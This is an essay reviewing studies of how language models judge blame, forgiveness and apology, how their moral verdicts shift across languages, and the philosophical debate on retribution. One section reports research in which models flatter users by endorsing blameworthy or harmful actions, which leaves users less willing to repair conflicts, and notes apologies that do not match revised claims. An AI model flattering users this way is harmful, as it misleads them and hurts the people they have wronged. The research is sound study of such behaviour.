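A model can also judge someone responsible for a bad outcome without making them bear the consequences. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models cases in which two patients need the same kidney. One patient has no history of harming their own health, while the other drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly. The researchers ran some models both with and without written reasoning, and compared the results with an earlier study of people.

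When asked whether the second patient was responsible for the unhealthy behaviour, people and models gave almost the same average ratings, 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But when asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose the patient without the unhealthy history. Reasoning models chose that patient 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%. Nearly all the models preferred to decide at random. The models also rated deciding on the basis of behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

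In their written reasoning, the models usually acknowledged their earlier judgment that the patient was responsible, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. But they were less likely than people to say that missing out on the kidney was the patient's own fault. Reasoning made most models hold patients more responsible, but it didn't make the models more likely to choose between patients on that basis. Llama 4 Scout was an exception and almost always chose the patient without the unhealthy history.

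The models also treated ignorance as more of an excuse than people did. If the patient didn't know the risks and had no easy way to find out, the models assigned much less responsibility, while people's ratings barely changed. The models were equally lenient toward patients who had received false information, whether from a person or an AI system.

People in this study reasoned more in line with desert, and the models more in line with equality. Many doctors and philosophers also think that blame should not decide who gets treatment, so this difference doesn't make the models wrong. The study also doesn't show that models would be lenient with a thief, because drinking too much doesn't wrong the other patient, and losing a kidney is far worse than losing two weeks' pay. In economic games, models readily took money from players who had divided it unfairly. But even if a model agrees that the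 cashier is entirely at fault, a manager can't tell from that whether it will recommend a suspension.

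## Do language models favour apology, repair and forgiveness?

Language models apologise freely and often recommend talking things through, but this doesn't show that they forgive or that their advice leads to repair. A model might cooperate with a player who has just cheated it in a game, yet advise a user to cut off a friend. It might also support a user so warmly that the user sees no reason to apologise. Researchers have tested how models respond to betrayal in games and how models' advice affects users, but have paid much less attention to which remedies models recommend.

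### Forgiveness in a repeated game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses a typical version, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they play several rounds, each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

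Suppose the other player cooperates (C) in every round except the third, when it defects (D). The table shows three possible responses.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other player | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Permanent retaliation | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Immediate forgiveness | C | C | C | C | C | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so it punishes the defection once and then returns to cooperation. Permanent retaliation earns the most here (21 points, against 17 for tit-for-tat and 15 for immediate forgiveness), but only because the other player keeps cooperating. A real opponent would probably stop, leaving both with 1 point a round. If both players use tit-for-tat, a single mistaken defection also lowers their scores, because they then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead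 of 3. A player who sometimes cooperates after a defection can end that cycle.

Early models differed sharply in how readily they forgave defection. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again with a player that had defected once, unless the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, in which case it resumed cooperating from the third round. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as especially forgiving towards players who defected only occasionally.

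Some of that forgiveness may have come from confusion. In one test in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2 switched to defecting after 5 to 10 rounds. It kept defecting when its prompt included only the last ten rounds, but drifted back to full cooperation after round 50 when the prompt included the whole history. The researchers suggest that the model may have had trouble using the information in a long prompt.

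Affonso tested 25 newer models and measured forgiveness as the chance that a model cooperates right after the other player defects. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time after the other player defected and 92.8% of the time after the other player cooperated. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 0.3% and 83.6%. Affonso calls Claude a "strict reciprocator" and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders".

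These labels exaggerate the difference. Tit-for-tat scores zero on this measure, although it cooperates again as soon as the other player does. GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5% of defections and is labelled a strict reciprocator, while Gemini 3 Pro forgave 2.8% and is labelled a grudge-holder. Gemini 2.0 Flash forgave more often than Claude Opus 4.6 (6.1%), but it rarely cooperated with anyone. To identify a grudge, we would need to know how a model responds after the other player starts cooperating again.

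Results also depend on the set-up. Affonso found that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2% of the time) than after cooperation (only 14.3%). *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes the same model as consistently cooperative, and reports that models like it often answer early defections with cooperation to repair trust.

### What models do after they apologise

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) added apologies to the game. They told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended, and each copy decided whether to send an apology of up to 30 words. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate. In a second experiment, a player who apologised could also compensate the other player by taking on some of their penalty points. For example, if the player who apologised had 0 penalty points and the other had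 10, taking on 5 would leave them equal.

The table covers cases in which only one player defected and that player then apologised. "Victim" means the player who cooperated. The first two columns of figures come from the first experiment and the other two from the second.

| Model | Apologiser cooperated | Victim cooperated | Paid compensation | Both cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
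| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that it would cooperate next, but one from Mistral was not. Claude was more likely to cooperate after apologising for its own defection (73%) than when it didn't apologise (41%). Its victims also cooperated more often when it apologised (76% compared with 46%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting, so we can't tell how they would have behaved without apologising.

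Mistral apologised even when it was the victim. It did so in all 30 cases with no earlier history, and although both players apologised each time, both then defected. After rounds in which both players had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% of the time if it didn't.

Compensation was no more reliable. When Claude apologised without paying, both players cooperated in 9 of 16 cases, compared with 3 of 14 when it paid. The models chose whether to pay, so these figures don't show that payment caused the difference. Claude also gave up little by paying, because the experiment ended after the next move and the adjusted penalties didn't count towards anything. Some players may have misread the game. One copy of Claude proposed that both should "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defecting.

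Gemini 3.1 Pro may be less of a grudge-holder than Affonso's games suggest. It cooperated after only 0.4% of defections in those games, but as the victim here it cooperated 46% of the time, when the defector had nearly always apologised. The apology may have helped, but some of Affonso's opponents defected in every round, and forgiving those would be unwise.

Models' apologies to users can be just as unconnected to what the models do next. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied what happens when a user disputes a model's claim. The models apologised in 22.5% of answers to mild challenges and 42.4% of answers to strong ones, but they didn't revise their claims correspondingly more often. When Grok 4.1 apologised, it stood by its claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often conceded.

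### Making a model more forgiving

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tried to adjust how forgiving a small model (Qwen 2.5-7B) is by altering its internal activity. They had the model answer moral dilemmas in a forgiving way and an unforgiving way, recorded its internal activity for both, and calculated the average difference. Adding that difference to the model's activity while it writes should make it more forgiving, and subtracting it should make it less so.

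When Sun and Zhang added the difference, another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the answers as more forgiving, but the choices often became less forgiving. In one game, the model decided how much of $100 to entrust to a player who had betrayed it before. Under a strong push towards forgiveness, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only around $30, less than it sent without the push. Pushing the model away from forgiveness had weaker and less consistent effects.

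This was one small model, and a cautious first payment can be a sensible way to rebuild trust. Even so, training a model on ratings of how forgiving its answers sound might mainly change its vocabulary.

### Helping someone with a bad reputation

Onlookers also judge people by whether they forgive. They may see a neighbour who refuses to help a known cheat as fair or as mean. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short cases in which one person asks another for something, such as money or food. The models judged whether the person who helped or refused was good or bad.

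Nearly all the models approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing. They differed when the person asking for help had a bad reputation. The table shows four standard rules for such cases. Its last column gives the level of cooperation, out of a maximum of 1, when a simulated population follows the rule and agrees about each person's reputation.

| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation |
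|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |

Most models fell between image score and simple standing, so they approved of helping a person with a bad reputation but disagreed about refusing to help one. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing, which allows mercy without requiring it. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, under which mercy is wrong.

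Stern judging does best in the simulation because it gives people a reason to treat others well. But when people hold different opinions of the same person, cooperation under Llama's rule falls almost to zero, because someone who refuses to help a person they consider bad looks bad to everyone who thinks better of that person. A model that advises many people who each know only part of a story is closer to the situation where opinions differ.

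### Which remedies do models recommend?

Few studies directly test whether models recommend restorative remedies. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), the closest large study, compared the top comments on 11,565 posts about relationships in a Reddit advice forum with answers from four inexpensive models. On a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the wording favoured leaving the partner, the comments averaged 0.58 and the models averaged between 0.20 and 0.40.

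The gap was larger on 153 posts, many about abuse or infidelity, where at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving. On these posts, the top comments scored 0.87 and the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. One woman described a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top comment called it abuse and told her to leave, while a model asked whether she had tried talking openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel.

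The forum's voters reward blunt answers, so the top comments aren't a standard of good advice. Leaving a partner isn't a punishment. A preference for conversation isn't necessarily restorative, because a woman who raises her feelings alone with a controlling partner has no facilitator and may lack the freedom to refuse or withdraw that the United Nations principles require.

Developers can also discourage punishment directly. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model not to endorse humiliation, public shaming or social punishment, and not to describe people as right or wrong. This may calm an argument, but a model that avoids naming wrongs could make repair harder if Daly is right that repair depends on everyone first acknowledging the wrong.

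Practitioners have started to describe what they would want instead. *AI for Abolition?* (Wang, Epps and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with nine people who run restorative and transformative justice processes in the United States. Transformative justice also tries to change the social conditions behind a harm. Six of the interviewees then joined a session to imagine useful tools.

The researchers used these conversations to draw up criteria for judging a model's answers. An answer should avoid words such as "punishment" and "shame", take account of unequal power, and treat everyone involved as able to take responsibility. It should also identify when a court or a university office would do more harm than good. The practitioners mostly wanted help with work behind the scenes, such as preparing agendas, recording outcomes and reflecting after a difficult session. One practitioner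 imagined a model that listened to a meeting and suggested questions, but no use on the final list involved a model dealing directly with participants.

Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier evaluation of language models on this kind of work, and they were still preparing their own. Their project belongs to a movement to abolish prisons, so a mediator attached to a court might choose different criteria. A simpler test would ask models to choose between a conference, a conference followed by a judge, and an ordinary court, as Gromet and Darley asked students to do.

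### Flattering advice and the will to apologise

There is much better evidence about how a model's advice affects the person who asks for it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues began by showing that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

That figure is probably a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. On 2,000 forum posts chosen because readers had blamed the narrator, the models endorsed the narrator 51% of the time. The human figure for those posts was therefore zero, and a rate can't be 49% higher than zero in relative terms. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's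 signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared answers that endorsed the user's behaviour with answers that disapproved of it. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read one of the two kinds of answer. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the endorsing answers on two seven-point scales, with the percentage change in brackets.

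| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (−21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them, but half a point is still a lot for one short conversation. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving answers, compared with 50% after endorsing ones.

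Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a human had written the answer detectably changed these effects. The endorsing answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the effects.

The main weakness is that no group received a neutral answer. Endorsement may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have made them more willing, and the experiments can't separate the two. Cheng and colleagues explain that people tended to read "neutral" answers as approval. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with anyone.

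*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five further studies with 3,075 people. Some used neutral and challenging models for comparison, and one followed people over time and included a group without AI. The paper focuses on how people feel about their relationships rather than whether they apologise.

### Why it matters that users like these answers

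Participants rated the endorsing answers 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the endorsing model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants considered endorsing and disapproving models equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery. It can be hard to spot. For example, when one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

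If developers train a model on users' ratings, these preferences become part of the training signal. A reward model would learn to score endorsement slightly higher, and preference optimisation can amplify that small difference until the model endorses users almost every time. The person who would have received the apology never rates the answer. Paid raters with no stake in a conflict might be less easily flattered, but developers also want users to return, and people returned more readily to the models that endorsed them.

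The Stanford researchers found that they could modify models to be less sycophantic, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

### Leniency towards the user is not restorative

Suppose the cashier asks a model for advice the night after taking the 400 pounds, and the model answers that anyone might have done the same after such a desperate week. This answer is lenient because it recommends no penalty. But the co-worker still can't pay the rent, and the cashier now has less reason to apologise or return the money.

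The model's answer excuses the cashier's theft, which is different from forgiving it. The leniency may also disappear when the co-worker asks, since models often affirm whichever side of a conflict is asking.

A restorative answer could be just as kind about the desperate week, but it would also include a clear statement that the theft was wrong, a question about how it had affected the co-worker, and a suggestion for how the cashier could start paying the money back. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the disapproving answers were harder on the user than the endorsing ones, but they were more restorative in the sense that they left people more willing to apologise.

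## Do a model's judgments of wrongdoing change with language and culture?

The same model can give a cashier and a co-worker different verdicts on the same theft, and its verdict can also change with the language used to describe the theft. Models' verdicts on everyday conflicts differ between English, Chinese, Hindi and other languages, but these differences only loosely follow their speakers' views. Nearly all of this research covers judgments about whether someone did wrong, rather than what should happen to them.

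### Why language is a poor stand-in for culture

Translation can change a story, which is a problem for the common test of giving a model the original and a translation and treating any difference between the verdicts as cultural. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, had a model translate Reddit posts into colloquial Chinese. YouTube became Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and a text message became a WeChat link. One English post mentioned a sister-in-law who lived at home while her mother paid many of her bills. The Chinese version described her as "lying flat", slang for giving up on work and ambition, which makes her sound more blameworthy.

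Models have also learned from far more text in some languages than in others, so an odd verdict in Hindi may reflect the model's poor Hindi rather than Indian values. The language can also suggest where the people in the story live. A model given the cashier's story in Swahili might assume that the shop is in Kenya or Tanzania, although nobody said so. And many languages are used in more than one society, as Spanish is in Madrid, Mexico City and Los Angeles.

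### Separating the story from the reasoning

Li and colleagues collected 847 conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?" and adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese test of moral judgment. They asked models to classify the narrator's behavior as wrong or reasonable, and varied the language of the story separately from the language in which they told the model to reason. Nine models judged every combination of English and Chinese, and four more judged only the all-English and all-Chinese versions.

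On average, the 13 models found the narrator at fault in 39.6% of the Reddit cases, while the forum's readers did so in 53.6%. In the Chinese cases, the models averaged 29.7%, compared with 50% for people. Every model found fault less often than people did in the Chinese cases, and all but Baidu's Ernie did so in the Reddit cases.

Ernie was also the model most affected by language. The table shows how often it blamed the narrator in the Reddit cases.

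| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the reasoning language moved Ernie's rate by about 24 percentage points on average (21.2 for English stories and 26.5 for Chinese ones), while changing the story language moved it by less than 3. Across all nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the rate by an average of 7.2 points in the Reddit cases and 6.9 in the Chinese cases. Changing the story language shifted it by 3.5 and 3.3 points on average.

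The paper's rates for individual models don't quite reproduce these averages. For the Reddit cases, they give about 11 points for the reasoning instruction and 7 for the story language. But when the researchers repeated the experiment on eight models with stories from Google Translate, they got 7.8 and 3.4. So the reasoning instruction fairly clearly mattered more than the story language, but it is less clear that it mattered twice as much. Some models hardly responded to either, such as Claude Sonnet 4, which shifted by less than 3 points for each.

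Most models became more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. Blame fell by an average of 5.6 points with the original translations but only 2.6 with Google's. That difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to attribute all of the leniency to the language itself.

### A change of language or a change of role?

To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers told each model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. This instruction gives the model a role to play as well as a language. In a small follow-up with 30 stories and three models, the researchers asked for answers in Chinese but told the models to keep the moral standards they would use in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by 12% to 33%, depending on the model, compared with the original instruction.

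Ernie's results suggest that telling a model it is a native English speaker can change its verdicts even if it doesn't reason in English. When Ernie judged the Chinese cases in Chinese, it never followed the instruction to reason in English. Yet it blamed the narrator 43.6% of the time with that instruction and 31.5% with the Chinese one. The language of its written reasoning can't explain this difference, so the words "native English speaker" probably do. Among the six models that nearly always followed the language instruction, reasoning language shifted verdicts by 5.2 points and story language by 3.5, a smaller gap than in the main result.

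### The paternity test

In one of the conflicts, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she first takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been together for only six months. A model condemned the parents' ultimatum when it judged the story in English but supported them when it judged the story in Chinese.

In the mixed versions, where the story was in one language and the reasoning in the other, the model's judgment depended on the language of the reasoning. It condemned the parents whenever it reasoned in English, giving priority to equality, and supported them whenever it reasoned in Chinese, giving priority to loyalty.

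We don't know whether reasoning in Chinese brings in Chinese family values, because the study didn't ask Chinese people what they thought of these parents. Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly concerns such as harm, loyalty and authority influenced each model's verdicts. The order of importance stayed much the same across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The language mostly changed how severely the models applied these priorities.

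Another of their examples suggests that models sometimes guess the setting from the language. In a Reddit post that didn't mention China, a woman had asked her sister and brother-in-law, who were staying with her, to stop showering together. In English, a model blamed the woman for imposing on guests who were under great stress. In Chinese, it excused her, partly because shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture".

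### What the human percentages mean

Readers had sided against the narrator in 53.6% of the posts in a filtered sample. This isn't the forum's usual rate, since an earlier count found that only 30% of verdicts blamed the narrator alone. The models were more lenient than these readers, which fits the other evidence from the forum. But the readers were self-selected, so the result doesn't show that the models are more lenient than Americans in general.

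The Chinese figure is even weaker evidence. The researchers rewrote multiple-choice test questions as first-person posts and converted each correct answer into a verdict for or against the narrator. The 50% comes from these converted answers. Nobody voted on the rewritten posts, so it doesn't measure how often people in China would have blamed the narrators.

### Local judgments in six languages

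A better test compares a model's answers in each language with the judgments of people who speak it. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 13 open models using UniMoral, a dataset with separate judgments from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A model that adjusted to local opinion could have done well in all six languages.

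The models matched English speakers best. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The researchers also translated the Chinese test that Li and colleagues had adapted. On that test the models did best in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. If switching to Chinese gave a model Chinese intuitions, we would expect it to do best in Chinese.

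The reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts did. In the explanations from one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, reasoning about consequences was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was. Limited ability in Hindi is at least as likely to explain this exception as an Indian emphasis on duty, because Qwen's Hindi explanations were also shorter, and across all the models Hindi had the lowest agreement with local judgments.

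Farid and colleagues also tried to trace OLMo 2's answers in each language to its training data, which is public. They searched the data for phrases that matched the answers and found that most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the answer. So the model had learned from local text, but this wasn't enough to make its judgments reflect local views. However, matching phrases can't show which documents shaped a verdict, and only about 3% of the English text matched word for word.

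### Bribes, taxes and unreliable institutions

People who live with corrupt officials may judge a bribe less harshly than people who can rely on honest ones. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether language reflects such experience in a way that models learn. Six models rated how acceptable various acts were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages ranging from Danish to Bengali. Denmark scores 89 out of 100 on an index of perceived corruption, where a higher score means less corruption, and Bangladesh scores 23.

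The first study used vignettes in which the institutional problem was explicit, such as whether it is acceptable to pay an official informally for a permit. Ratings of these cases varied no more between languages than ratings of private matters such as deceiving a friend. Language explained less than 0.2% of the variation across all ratings.

The second study added ambiguous vignettes, which left unclear whether the institutions were failing. Ratings of these vignettes varied more between languages than ratings of private matters did, with a large effect size of 1.11. For the explicit vignettes, the effect was 0.60 and could have been due to chance. In the ambiguous vignettes, models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali about cases involving predatory officials or betrayal of an organisation.

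Powdthavee suggests that words such as "bribe" trigger a uniform response that models learn during alignment training, while vaguer wording lets associations from each language affect their judgments. This is plausible, but the study provides only weak support. The main test, which directly compared ambiguous and explicit vignettes, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.086). Differences between languages weren't clearly related to differences between institutions either. The correlation was 0.16 across all nine languages and rose to 0.52 only when Powdthavee excluded Chinese after seeing the results.

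The differences were also small. Even for the ambiguous vignette whose ratings varied most across the nine languages, the languages' average ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.34 points.

Chinese didn't fit the pattern because the models answered much as they did in Danish, although China and Denmark have very different institutions. In Chinese, DeepSeek's model judged corruption and similar subjects more strictly than Western models did, but it wasn't stricter about private matters. Powdthavee attributes this difference to political content moderation. If that is right, a model's answers in Chinese can reflect what a company is allowed to publish as well as what people in China believe.

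### Do models reproduce a society's intuitions?

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with large surveys of people's values. The model's answers varied by language, but this variation didn't preserve the moral differences between countries.

Other studies have found more of a cultural pattern. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reports that models' moral reasoning adapts to each language rather than following English norms everywhere. Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda found that ChatGPT gave more conservative answers in Polish than in Swedish, according to Notes from Poland's *ChatGPT more conservative in Polish finds academic study* (2025). They attribute this to its training data, since Poland's views on abortion are among the most conservative in Europe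 and Sweden's among the most liberal. According to PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different*, answers depended on the situation more often when prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English.

These results are compatible because a model can pick up a strong local opinion on a much-debated subject such as abortion and still miss most of the differences between societies. Showing that answers vary by language is also much easier than showing that they match local opinion, and Farid and colleagues and Vicario and colleagues both found a poor match.

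A model could also match each country's average and still misrepresent the people there. In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, people within each country disagreed widely, but models' answers in four of the five languages mostly reflected secular and self-expression values. Some models switched to more traditional answers, but only in Hindi.

One of the clearest differences between human societies is how much an honest mistake excuses a harm, but none of these studies tested it. No one seems to have checked whether a model excuses accidents less readily in Fijian or Hausa than in English.

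### Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular society

A user can tell a model to answer as a Saudi or an American would, without changing the language. Such prompts usually move the answers in the right direction but make societies look more alike than they are.

In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) asked JEV 24 questions about cultural values in each of 12 Saudi and 12 American roles. JEV is a model that returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The Saudi and American roles were more alike in Arabic, where they reproduced 62% of the expected difference between the two countries, compared with 87% in English. The roles also reversed the expected difference on one dimension, long-term orientation.

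*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports a similar problem with ordinary manners. An earlier study, however, found that models estimate American norms better than most Americans do. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), five of eight models came reasonably close to Indian values when told to answer as people from India. None came very close to Chinese values, although two of the models were Chinese. Powdthavee also cites work by Haslett and colleagues, which found that asking models to role-play as Chinese people barely reduced their tendency to give Western answers.

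González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, used roles to study something closer to punishment, the rejection of offers in the ultimatum game. They told GPT-3.5 to play as a representative member of one of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza and the Tsimane. They wrote each role from a cultural profile that a model had compiled from web pages. Rejections differed between the roles, and the researchers say the simulated players behaved broadly like real people where data existed.

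This evidence is weaker than it sounds because economists have published results from these games for most of the six societies, and both the web pages and GPT-3.5's training data may have contained them. The Yanomami are a better test because nobody had published such results for them. The simulated Yanomami often rejected low offers, but without human data we can't tell whether real Yanomami would.

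Asking for one representative member also hides disagreement. The researchers ran each role 100 times, but the variation came from randomness in the model's output rather than from 100 different people. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) avoids this problem by naming a population, such as adults living in Argentina in 2017, and asking for the probability that a member would choose each point on a ten-point scale. In principle, the answer could show a country split between people who would forgive the cashier and people who would want the cashier fired.

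### The missing studies of punishment and forgiveness

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly measure how a model's choices about punishment, compensation or forgiveness change with the language of the prompt, though a few experiments come close.

*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) had models play the ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one version, the responding player's earnings differed significantly between languages. But a responder can earn less because the offers were lower or because it rejected more of them, so earnings don't measure punishment.

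*FAIRGAME* (2025) found that models played the prisoner's dilemma inconsistently across languages. The "penalties" it reports are the players' scores in the game, not punishments they chose for each other. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) later built on the same software to identify which strategies, including tit-for-tat, models seemed to follow in several languages. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring forgiveness by language, but a strategy label doesn't show how a model would respond to an apology or an offer of repayment.

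Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, studied reactions to wrongdoing more directly, but without comparing cultures. They asked 871 people how family, acquaintances and strangers would and should respond to someone who broke a social norm. People expected strangers to do nothing about 60% of the time. The six models tested predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation. They also largely failed to predict the shame and guilt that people expected observers to feel on behalf of someone close to them. These feelings can lead a relative to mediate or to compensate the victim.

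The response options included doing nothing, gossip, confrontation and avoidance, much like those Eriksson and colleagues had asked people in 57 countries to rate. Researchers could give models the same vignettes in those countries' languages and compare the answers with the existing ratings. The original survey left out apology and repayment, so to study repair, researchers would also need to add those options and ask people in each country about them.

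## Are retributive or restorative intuitions the better guide to justice?

The experiments described so far measure how people and language models judge wrongdoing, not whether they judge it correctly. Most people want serious offenders punished for what they did, but this intuition can be wrong even though it is popular, and the wish for repair can be wrong too. Philosophers have argued about where these intuitions come from and whether anyone is responsible enough to deserve punishment. Criminologists have tested what happens when victims and offenders meet.

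The philosophical arguments cast more doubt on the idea that a wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself than on the idea that nobody should suffer more than they deserve. Restorative programmes seem to reduce reoffending a little, and victims who take part tend to be more satisfied. Neither result can show whether someone who has made amends still deserves a penalty.

### Where the wish to punish comes from

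A debunking argument tries to show that a belief comes from a source that has no connection with the truth. If a manager decided who had broken into a locker by tossing a coin, anyone who found out would have reason to stop trusting the verdict, even without evidence that someone else did it. Greene (2008) uses this kind of argument against retributive judgments in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*.

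Greene first claims that these judgments come mainly from anger, and cites the Princeton experiments on embezzlers and polluters among the evidence. Greene then explains the anger by its effects on our ancestors. People who punished cheats made cheating less attractive, which kept cooperation going and helped group members pass on their genes.

Greene thinks evolution gave people a direct desire to punish, much as it gave them hunger rather than a theory of nutrition. It could instead have given them a desire for future cooperation and the ability to work out when punishment would secure it. The direct desire is simpler, but it also makes people want punishment when it will do no good.

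The evolutionary explanation of people's anger at wrongdoers doesn't depend on whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer. People would feel the same anger if nobody deserved to suffer, so the anger is poor evidence that anyone does. Wrongdoers might still deserve to suffer, but then it would be a coincidence that evolution gave people feelings that match the moral truth.

Greene sees Kant's theory of punishment as an attempt to justify a feeling. He compares retributive philosophers to a woman called Alice, who says she chooses partners for their wit and kindness. Her friend notices that she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. The obvious explanation is that Alice likes tall people and makes up the other reasons afterwards.

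Anger also responds to details that can't affect what someone deserves. Greene cites an experiment by Small and Loewenstein in which players could pay to punish someone who had been selfish in a game. They spent almost twice as much when they already knew the selfish player's number as when they still had to draw it, although the number gave no information about the person. Anger is therefore a poor guide to the size of a penalty, but someone could accept that and still think selfish players deserve some penalty.

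The claim about anger is also less secure than Greene suggests. In the British study, participants who were told to think carefully before asking for facts about a case were just as interested in desert as those who were not. If retributive judgments were only flashes of anger, we would expect a few seconds' thought to weaken them.

### Moore's appeal to guilt

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends retributive judgments by appealing to particular cases. *Does suffering suffice* (Bauer and Poama, 2020) describes one that he adapted from a real rape and robbery in Alaska. In Moore's version, an accident after the crime leaves the offender harmless, and an inheritance removes any motive to steal. The state could also pretend to punish him without anyone ever finding out. Actually punishing him would prevent no further crime, yet Moore expects most people to think that justice still requires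 it.

One challenge to the retributive intuition is Nietzsche's idea of *ressentiment*, which Moore describes as a mixture of feelings such as resentment, fear, envy and cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if retributive judgments only express these feelings, we have little reason to trust them. Moore answers by asking us to imagine that we committed the crime ourselves. A decent person who had killed someone would feel terrible guilt and think they deserved almost any suffering. This feeling can't be envy of the offender or cruelty towards a stranger, so Moore considers it more trustworthy.

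This is a good reply to Nietzsche but a weaker one to Greene, because guilt may have evolved for its effects too. Guilty people apologise and try to win back trust, which would have been useful whether or not they deserved to suffer. Bauer and Poama also cite the philosopher Victor Tadros, who doubts that people feel guilty because they think they deserve to suffer. More plausibly, they suffer because they recognise that they did wrong. If so, they may most want to put it right.

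Moore appeals to considered judgments as well as feelings. He thinks a principle gains support when it fits many of our considered judgments about particular cases. Every moral theory, including those that reject retribution, has to start from some judgments like these.

### Does the argument prove too much?

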